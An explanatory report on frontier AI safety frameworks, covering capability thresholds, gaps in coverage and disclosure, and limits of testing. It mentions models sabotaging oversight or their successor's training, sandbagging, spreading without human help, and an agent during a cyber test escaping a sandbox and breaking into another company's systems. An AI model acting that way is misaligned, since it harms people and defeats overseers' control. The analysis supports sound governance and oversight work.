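# Gaps between governed and actual capability in frontier AI frameworks, and how they come to light

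## What is the gap between governed and actual capability?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish policies that list dangerous abilities a model might have, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the protections the company must have ready for each. The gap between governed and actual capability is the difference between what such a policy provides for and what the model can do. A model may have an ability that no rule covers, or the rule may not apply to that model. The company's tests may have missed the ability, or the company may know about it and not have told anyone.

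The models concerned are usually called frontier models, meaning those at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines them in similar terms, with no fixed minimum for size or computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology advances. Lawmakers tend to prefer a measurable threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's guide to the act. A model that matches frontier abilities with less computation than that would meet the first definition but not California's.

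### How a framework works

A frontier framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to safeguards and decisions. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These policies address harm on a very large scale, so they leave out most of what can go wrong with AI. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and highly autonomous models.

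The basic unit of a framework is the capability threshold, a described ability that triggers safeguards or a decision once a model has it. The rule takes the form "if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place before step Z". For example, if a model can guide someone with basic biology training through making a known pathogen, filters that block such requests must be working before the company offers the model to the public.

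The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the industry's own association, explains the practical appeal of this arrangement. A company can design protections in advance without paying to put them in place before any model has the ability they guard against. The report also separates two decisions that the if-then formula combines: first whether the model has the ability, and then whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead. Step Z also varies. OpenAI ties its "High" level mainly to release, while its "Critical" level also calls for safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

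To find out whether a model can do X, developers run a dangerous-capability test, in which their staff or outside experts give the model tasks that would matter to an attacker, such as breaking into a practice computer network. Red teaming is a related exercise in which a dedicated team looks for weaknesses and ways to misuse the model. A safeguard is any measure that keeps an ability from turning into harm. Some safeguards sit between the model and its users (filters, access checks, monitoring of use). Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the filters.

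Much of this happens before the public sees anything. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer a wider definition because it covers more of the risky uses. Theirs includes any model doing sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or creating training data, even if customers can use the same model. The narrower definition is more useful here because nobody outside the company can try a model that only employees can use. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic used its Mythos model widely in-house during the later stages of its development, and that staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain from the Mythos Preview version.

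### Governed, assessed and actual capability

"Capability" can mean three different things in this setting, and a lot of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Governed capability is the range of abilities for which a framework specifies what the developer must do, in the models the framework covers. The phrase is descriptive, not an established term. Assessed capability is what the developer concludes a model can do, based on its own tests and experts. Actual capability is what the model can do with the best tools, prompting and effort, whether or not anyone has measured it.

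A model's actual capability is usually at least as high as its assessed capability. If a model breaks into the practice network, it can break into practice networks of that kind. If it fails, it may lack the capability, or the test may have used a clumsy prompt, left out a tool or allowed too little time. Elicitation is the specialist term for the prompting, tools and further training that bring out a model's best performance in a test. "Ruling out" means concluding with enough confidence that a model is below a threshold, and the reliability of that conclusion depends on the quality of the elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, found a commitment to full elicitation in seven of twelve frameworks.

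The floor can also go out of date. Users find better methods after release, and when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody can recall the weights after such a release. A developer that later learns it underestimated the model's capability has few safeguards left to add.

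Calling a capability "governed" means only that a rule exists for it, not that the rule is good or that the company follows it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. In some frameworks it is hard to tell where the governed range ends. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve, all but Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's.

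### Four kinds of gap

A hypothetical company has a new model named Heron. The company's framework has one rule, which requires filters and customer checks to be in place before the public release of any model that can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help.

The testers give Heron forty practice break-ins and a basic set of tools. It succeeds in three, and the company concludes that it is below the threshold. Heron is not retrained, but when an engineer tries again a month later with better tools and a longer time limit, it succeeds in thirty. There has been a **measurement gap** since the first test, meaning that Heron's actual capability was higher than its assessed capability.

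The company now accepts that Heron is over the threshold, but it has not released the model. Its programmers use Heron in-house to write code. The rule covers only public release, so it doesn't require filters for this use, and Heron runs inside the company's own systems without them. This is a **coverage gap**, which means that a model, or a use of it, falls outside the framework's scope.

Heron then turns out to be able to do most of the research needed to build its successor, but the framework has no threshold for AI research. A **level gap** exists when a model has an ability for which the framework defines no threshold or no safeguards. A level gap can also occur at the top of a scale, when a model far exceeds the highest level and the framework's only safeguards were designed for a weaker model.

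The simpler kind of level gap exists in real frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of three leading developers and found that Anthropic had none. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold and safeguards for later. Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped the category. Anthropic kept testing for cyber ability, but no result would have triggered a safeguard under the policy. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains a partial remedy for scales whose top tier a model has already reached. It asks developers to define, for each major risk, at least one tier that their model has not yet reached.

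Finally, the company writes up what it has learned about Heron in an internal memo. The model's public page still shows the result of the first test, three successes out of forty, and the government has seen nothing newer. The **disclosure gap** is the difference between the developer's own assessment and the lower one given to the public or the authorities. Outsiders sometimes discover this gap by accident, as with the leak about Anthropic's Mythos or the breach at Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that exposed an unreleased OpenAI model.

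Heron has a problem under every heading, and the problems affect one another. The engineer's retest shrank the measurement gap but opened the disclosure gap, because the company then knew something that its public page did not reflect. Better testing will often have this effect. The lack of a disclosure gap is not necessarily to a company's credit, since the company may never have tested its models thoroughly.

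The gaps also differ in how easily a developer can notice them. Somebody in the company must know about a disclosure gap, or there would be no higher assessment to disclose. A developer can easily find a coverage gap by comparing the framework's scope with a list of the models that staff are running. It can find a level gap once somebody has seen the ability, but an ability that nobody thought to test for will stay hidden. A developer cannot know the present size of the measurement gap, because knowing it would mean that the assessment had already caught up. It can, however, suspect that the gap is there and leave a margin by acting before test results reach the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that frameworks differ in how large a margin they leave.

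### Where the frameworks came from

The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team later became METR. Anthropic (2023) published the first framework on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the framework's most notable feature as a promise to pause building larger models, or delay releasing them, whenever their abilities ran ahead of the required safeguards. Version 3.0 of the framework no longer contains that promise. OpenAI followed with a "beta" framework on 18 December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its own on 17 May 2024. Days later, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined afterwards. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the signatories promised to publish thresholds for "intolerable"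 risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them.

Many of the frameworks arrived in early 2025, ahead of a follow-up summit in France. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted twelve developers with a framework in September 2026, the same twelve that METR had listed nine months earlier. The number may now be thirteen, because the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.AI) and the social enterprise Concordia AI jointly issued Tse and colleagues' framework for downloadable models in November 2026. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* had listed Zhipu, along with Mistral and MiniMax, among the Seoul signatories that had published nothing. The new framework offers protocols to open-weight developers in general, so it is debatable whether it counts as a company's own policy.

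The documents also change. Anthropic alone had published nine versions by July 2026. A company can open or close a level gap or a coverage gap by editing the text, without changing the model, so any statement about either gap needs a version number.

### What a gap means for people outside the company

Regulators, auditors and the public turn to the framework's text to learn what a developer has promised, as Zhu notes, and most have little other information. Companies often run their own tests and don't open them to inspection, which makes it hard for a third party to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. So people read the level as a summary of how dangerous the model is. A regulator who learns that Heron "has not reached the cyber threshold" will probably conclude that Heron poses little threat to networks. That statement was an honest report of the first test, but it was wrong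 about Heron and had nothing to do with Heron's ability in AI research. Comparing companies by their levels is risky for a similar reason. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same cyber ability could meet OpenAI's "High" threshold without triggering Google DeepMind's, which depends on the expected harm.

A gap does not prove bad faith. Frameworks have to provide for abilities that do not exist yet. Anthropic once compared this to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of developing a dangerous new power. Even a rulebook written in good faith would miss things about such cars. Measurement gaps also arise in careful laboratories. And a company can have good reasons for not disclosing how it uses and guards an unreleased model, since the details could help competitors or help attackers get around the safeguards.

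Still, the incentives deserve some suspicion. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic said this gave it an incentive not to make the declaration, and cited that as a reason for rewriting the policy. Williams and Freund report this admission in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and add that the new transparency measures still rely largely on self-reporting. The secrecy argument also has limits. Charnock and colleagues think developers can address most of the legitimate worries by publishing a summary and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted auditors. If they are right, trade secrets may explain why the public has not heard about a model like Heron, but they are a poor reason for not telling the regulator.

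## How do the frameworks define capability levels, and which models do they cover?

The hypothetical company that built Heron had a single rule, but real frameworks have more, and the rules for a model like Heron would be quite different depending on who built it. Three documents cover most of the strongest models on the market: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind follows, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

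Anthropic's framework is version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026 and apparently still the newest. Google's is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. OpenAI's is older, version 2 from 15 April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It appears not to have published the new version by early December, so it was applying the April 2025 version to a model it released in September 2026.

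### What counts as a level

OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous. It reaches Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

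A High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model needs them during development. However, OpenAI also requires security controls for High models during development. The weights of a High model therefore need protection from theft well before launch, but its filters and monitoring only need to be in place by then.

The main thresholds in Google's framework are Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. In April 2026, Google added lower thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels, or TCLs, for the risk of harm that is "significant" but not "severe". Google doesn't define either word by a number of deaths or a dollar amount.

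Google's Critical Capability Level (CCL) marks the point where a model begins to add to the risk of severe harm, so it is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. Someone who hears that a Google model has reached a "critical" level and an OpenAI model only a "high" one could easily misjudge which is more dangerous.

Anthropic also used to have a numbered scale. Its AI Safety Levels were sets of required controls, and a more capable model needed a higher-numbered set. Anthropic now uses those numbers only to describe protections it already has, because it found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". The current policy has four thresholds. For each one, it gives Anthropic's own plans, which the company expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following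 them unilaterally".

Most of the recommendations describe an argument that a developer should be able to make, such as a strong case that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This allows developers to adopt better methods as they emerge, but Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Anthropic also sets a higher threshold for harm than OpenAI does, giving existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples of catastrophic risk.

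### Cyberattacks

The companies differ most on cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that would matter in a real attack.

The Critical definition needs some vocabulary. A zero-day is a flaw that the makers of the software do not yet know about. An exploit is a working method of attacking through a flaw. A hardened system is one whose owners have deliberately made it difficult to attack. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

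- Equipped with tools, and with no human stepping in, it can find zero-days and build working exploits for them. It must be able to do this at all levels of severity and in many critical real-world systems that are hardened.
- Given nothing more than a high-level goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from beginning to end.

The first condition is about breadth, and a model could meet it in a laboratory by producing exploits that nobody uses. The second is about planning and execution. In principle, a model could meet it using publicly known flaws, as long as the strategy was new.

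Neither condition contains a number, so whether a model meets them depends largely on how OpenAI interprets "many", "hardened" and "novel". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach Critical. Part of the evidence was a complete attack on a hardened browser, in which Astra escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. The rating is probably right, but OpenAI did not explain how many systems count as "many", and it based the rating on its investigation as a whole.

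Google has one cyber CCL. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm also depends on attackers and defenders, so the same model could in principle fall back below the CCL if banks and hospitals improved their defences. Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal a model with this ability, but it recommends security designed to protect only against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It argues that automated defence and social adaptation would reduce the harm from a theft, and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

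Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still has no cyber threshold, so a model that OpenAI would rate Critical for its hacking could have no special status under it. Anthropic may well restrict such a model outside the framework, since it describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons look much more alike. OpenAI's High level covers a model that gives "novices" (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's first threshold is nearly the same, covering significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree in making or obtaining such weapons and using them. Google's CCL refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and also covers radiological and nuclear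 weapons. OpenAI has no threshold for those two, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a second, higher threshold for new kinds of weapon. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that US health authorities class as the most dangerous, or if it can, once connected to laboratory equipment, make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

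A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it lets a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates develop a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. A model that replaces the missing specialist crosses this threshold even if it adds nothing to what the specialist could already do. Whether it also crosses OpenAI's threshold depends on whether the PhD graduates are "experts", a word that OpenAI leaves undefined.

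Google's framework has one CCL for these weapons and no level above it. It also has a lower level, a TCL, for models that create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm.

The safeguards at the lower threshold are fairly concrete. OpenAI requires security controls, and it requires protection against misuse before it offers the model to anyone outside the company. For that protection, it can rely on the model's refusals, monitoring that catches abusers in time, or limiting access to people it trusts. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current ASL-3 protections, which include separate AI classifiers that screen conversations, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security for the model's weights.

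For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It will also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them. The industry column in the same row of the policy sets out what Anthropic thinks the danger calls for, which is more than it promises to do itself. Under that standard, even a well-funded and well-staffed attacker should be unlikely to get round the safeguards reliably. This would probably take security at about level 4 on a scale by RAND, a US research organisation, where higher levels mean protection against more capable thieves. Anthropic writes that it expects to meet the industry standard continuously for the lower weapons threshold, but it makes no such statement for this higher one.

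### AI research and misaligned models

All three companies have thresholds for models that speed up AI research, since a model that can improve its successors could soon make every other dangerous ability achievable. OpenAI's High level applies when a model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Its higher level, Critical, means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by an AI agent that is better at research than human scientists or by progress at five times the 2024 speed, sustained for several months. At that speed, an advance like the one from its o1 model to its o3 model would take about four weeks.

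Google has separate CCLs for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration CCL when Google has used it to develop AI and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation CCL when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google recommends RAND security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt level 4 together.

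Anthropic also has two tests, and a model needs to meet only one. Under the first, models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Under the second, AI progress has doubled in speed, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. "Doubled" means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which multiply to a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a year at double speed must bring the same. Anthropic compares the new pace with what it would otherwise have expected, and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

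Thresholds of this kind are awkward because they measure the speed of a whole company. A shortage of chips or new ideas could slow everything else down and hide a very large contribution from the model. Anthropic said in July 2026 that the threshold has not been crossed if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasoned that the trend would then probably continue, whereas the threshold is meant to identify a take-off. This is coherent, but it means that a model can already do a great deal of the research and still be below the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Confirmation also comes late because it requires a sustained change in speed, and OpenAI calls its own version a "lagging" indicator.

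A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google's TCL for misalignment covers models that can work out relevant details of their situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches it when Google can no longer rule out, without extra safeguards, that the model could significantly undermine human control. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how the model is used. It applies to AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successor or with the evidence about its own safety. It plans to describe the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports.

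OpenAI has no separate threshold for misalignment. It gives levels only to abilities that meet five criteria, including that they can be measured. Abilities that do not meet them all can go into Research Categories, which have no levels. These categories include sandbagging (performing differently in tests than in real use), undermining safeguards, and surviving and spreading without human help. It is reasonable not to set a level that nobody can measure, but this leaves some of the abilities that would make the other levels unreliable without levels of their own.

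*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. That is correct for OpenAI's list of thresholds. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High or Critical in any category, but only as a "potential response", which is a weaker promise.

Only Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google calls the threshold exploratory. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework, through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

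### The frameworks side by side

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
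| Levels | Two in each domain | Five CCLs and two lower TCLs (weapons, misalignment) | Four thresholds, two of them for weapons |
| What they trigger | High: security controls, plus safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development | CCL: a recommended security level, a risk assessment and a safety case. TCL: a risk assessment and adequate security | Anthropic's own plans for each threshold, and discussion in public Risk Reports |
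| Who decides | The CEO or a delegate, on advice from an internal group; the board can reverse the decision | An unnamed "governance function" | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and a trust |
| Undefined at the top | The safeguards that a Critical model needs | Any misuse level above "level 1" | How strong an argument for safety must be; any level for cyber |

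At a CCL, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Its staff develop and test safeguards against misuse, which Google does not prescribe, and estimate the remaining risk. Google can release the model once the responsible body accepts the estimate. Staff may take into account what other companies' models can already do and how well those companies guard them. Google may also choose a lower security level than it recommends if it judges the existing level adequate. OpenAI may lower its requirements when a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

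The bottom row of the table contains real level gaps. OpenAI's framework specifies no safeguards for Critical models and requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified them. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026 and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released it two days later. OpenAI published the requirements for a Critical cyber model in the blog post announcing the rating. Safeguards must stop malicious users from developing attacks with the model, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. The framework does not indicate whether a blog post is enough to specify a standard and end a halt.

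Google labels each of its misuse CCLs "level 1" and defines no level 2, so a model far beyond the cyber threshold gets the same recommended security as one that has only just reached it. Google can still choose stronger measures when a model reaches a level, but it states that it may not settle the specifics until then, so outsiders can't know in advance what those measures would be.

Anthropic has quite detailed plans for automated research, the highest of its thresholds. It intends to log and analyse all critical activity in its AI development, run ambitious security research projects and publish an outside review of its Risk Reports. It does not guarantee how safe such an advanced model would be. It promises to delay development and deployment if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a convincing case for safety. The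 promise does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is a plausible scenario. In other cases, Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Company leaders mostly make the decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. The board and the trust must approve the Risk Report only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already create. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine companies by the non-profit and a panel of seven experts, recommends that OpenAI's leadership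 lose its power to override the advisory group. The review also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment independently of the executives.

### Which models count

A threshold affects only the models that the framework covers. The three companies tie most of their duties to deployment, but only Google defines internal deployment, as a release "restricted to Google employees for internal use".

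OpenAI applies its framework to "any new or updated deployment" that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing report deals with the risk. This includes every frontier model that it plans to release. It can also include an older model if OpenAI publishes the weights or an update makes the model unexpectedly stronger. The framework also covers "significant agents deployed only internally" (agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

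Google does a full assessment "prior to the first external deployment" of a new frontier model. It defines a frontier model partly as one whose abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". It may skip the assessment for small private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It does a lighter check on later versions of a model before deciding whether to repeat the full assessment.

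Google's rules for using its models internally depend on the type of danger. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google requires deployment safeguards only when it releases the model to outsiders. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with employees who might misuse a model. For AI research and misalignment, it also covers "high-risk internal deployments", such as using a model to build internal security infrastructure or automate AI research. This distinction is sensible if the main worry about a cyber model is a criminal customer, but less reassuring if the worry is the model itself, because the internal deployment safeguards then apply only if Google has noticed that the model has also reached one of the research or misalignment levels.

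Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released to the public. The report must also cover a model that only staff can use if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic makes such a determination between reports, and has not already publicly analysed comparable risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

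Under this rule, the 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, which may be some time after staff started using the model. The test for internal models also omits chemical and biological weapons, which the test for public models includes. If an internal model were far better than its predecessors at designing pathogens but no more worrying in other ways, Anthropic would not have to include it in a Risk Report until it released the model.

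The three companies would treat Heron differently when it can break into well-defended networks and programmers are using it in-house. OpenAI would probably rate it High for cybersecurity, and large-scale internal use would then require safeguards against misalignment as well as protection for the weights. Heron might or might not reach Google's cyber CCL. If it did, Google would have to secure the weights, but the hacking ability alone would not require any safeguards on internal use. Heron's hacking ability would not cross any threshold at Anthropic.

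Later, Heron can do most of the research needed to build its successor. Anthropic must now report on Heron if it works autonomously on a large scale. Google treats this kind of use as high-risk and requires safeguards if Heron has reached one of the relevant levels. At OpenAI, a High rating for self-improvement adds only security controls, which Heron already needed because of its cyber rating. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore first act on different models, even though each is following its own framework.

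### Models still in research

None of the three frameworks has a clause specifically about research prototypes, which are still being trained and tested and which staff may not yet use for their work. OpenAI comes closest to a rule. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI says "we will select an appropriate checkpoint during development" (a copy of the model saved partway through training) and apply the framework to that. Google runs its risk process on "various checkpoints or versions of a model", but only "as appropriate". Anthropic's reporting rule applies to models that it has deployed, publicly or internally, and a model still in training usually hasn't been deployed in either way.

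OpenAI's rule for Critical models applies during development, whatever the plans for release, but most of the required testing happens before a deployment. If the forecast of a model's capability is too low and nobody selects a checkpoint for testing, the model could cross the Critical threshold in training without anybody at OpenAI knowing that the stricter rule applied. The coverage gap in testing would then have caused a measurement gap.

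A model can also do damage at this stage, without a customer using it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents taking a cyber test for OpenAI broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement about Astra.

OpenAI has since written more about research models than it did in its framework. In September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and reward). OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. The main protection in the research stage is a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to contain the model.

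OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to show how it meets new laws, is separate from these posts. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. A research model could be outside its scope and still come under the older framework, which, according to OpenAI (2026), includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

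The Future of Life Institute asked companies three questions about internal deployments in the survey for its 2026 index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The institute gave Google DeepMind credit for adding internal deployment to its framework, and Z.ai credit for some measures against internal threats. In July, it advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before a model goes into broad use among staff, "rather than after". By the time OpenAI released Astra in September, it had an alignment check that could block a model from internal use.

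### How the texts score

Researchers at SaferAI published the most detailed grading of these documents, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in December 2025. They scored the twelve companies on 65 criteria in four areas (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance) and gave a quotation and a reason for each score. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

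Those low scores measure a young industry against aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. It is more useful to compare companies with the best existing practice on each criterion. A company that copied all of those practices would score 54%, roughly three times the median. The largest shortfall was in governance, where the best practices added up to 75% and the median company scored 20%. Appointing a risk officer or setting up an internal audit requires no new science, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on audit.

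The main weakness was vagueness. The researchers concluded that the commitments were often too loose for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had complied. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because the texts relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Google's version 3.1, which is more recent than the study, still relies on both words. Most companies also scored close to zero on processes for finding risks that nobody has thought of yet. This matters for level gaps because a company is unlikely to write a threshold for an ability it never looked for.

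The Future of Life Institute's panel reached a similar view of newer versions of the frameworks. Using evidence up to early June 2026, it graded Anthropic's framework B−, OpenAI's C+ and Google DeepMind's C, and complained that the companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. SaferAI gave its scores before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the 34% applies to the earlier version.

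A more basic limit of SaferAI's method, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they graded documents, and a company may not do what its documents say. A company that ignored its own framework would keep its score. The researchers also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and some of the scoring was a matter of judgment. The method can also score a company too low. OpenAI's check on models before internal use is a real safeguard, but it is not in the April 2025 framework, so someone grading that text would give OpenAI no credit for it.

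## How well can tests show which level a model has reached?

A framework describes its thresholds in words, such as significant help to a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. No single test matches such a description, so the developer has to build tasks that stand in for it and judge whether the results amount to the ability described. Failure on those tasks is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability than success is that the model has it, yet developers rely on failure whenever they conclude that a model is below a threshold.

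### From a description to a decision

Testing starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, what steps they would take and where they would get stuck. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview of industry practice, uses the example of a novice planning a biological attack. If experts believe a lack of laboratory skill stops such people, testers need to find out whether a model can make up for that lack.

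Testers can't let volunteers make a real pathogen, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that call for similar skills. The simplest approach is to compare the new model's scores on standard biology tests with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. This is enough if the new model is clearly weaker, but a frontier model usually isn't. Testers can then check whether the model removes a particular obstacle, such as the missing laboratory skill. If no obstacle seems to remain, they can simulate a large part of the attack and compare the results of novices who use the model with those of novices who don't. The Frontier Model Forum presents these as steps of increasing effort, though developers often run them in parallel.

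The next step is elicitation, the attempt to get the model's best performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how this works for software tasks. The testers first connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. They try out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the real test on a separate, larger set, with six attempts at each task. Afterwards, they look for cheating and check whether the model had a large enough budget to finish. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

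Skipping part of this can make a big difference. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked two basic techniques, chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason in writing before it answers) and best-of-N (taking several answers and keeping the best). If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, someone who lets it try 20 times and can recognise a correct answer has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and it began tracking such omissions.

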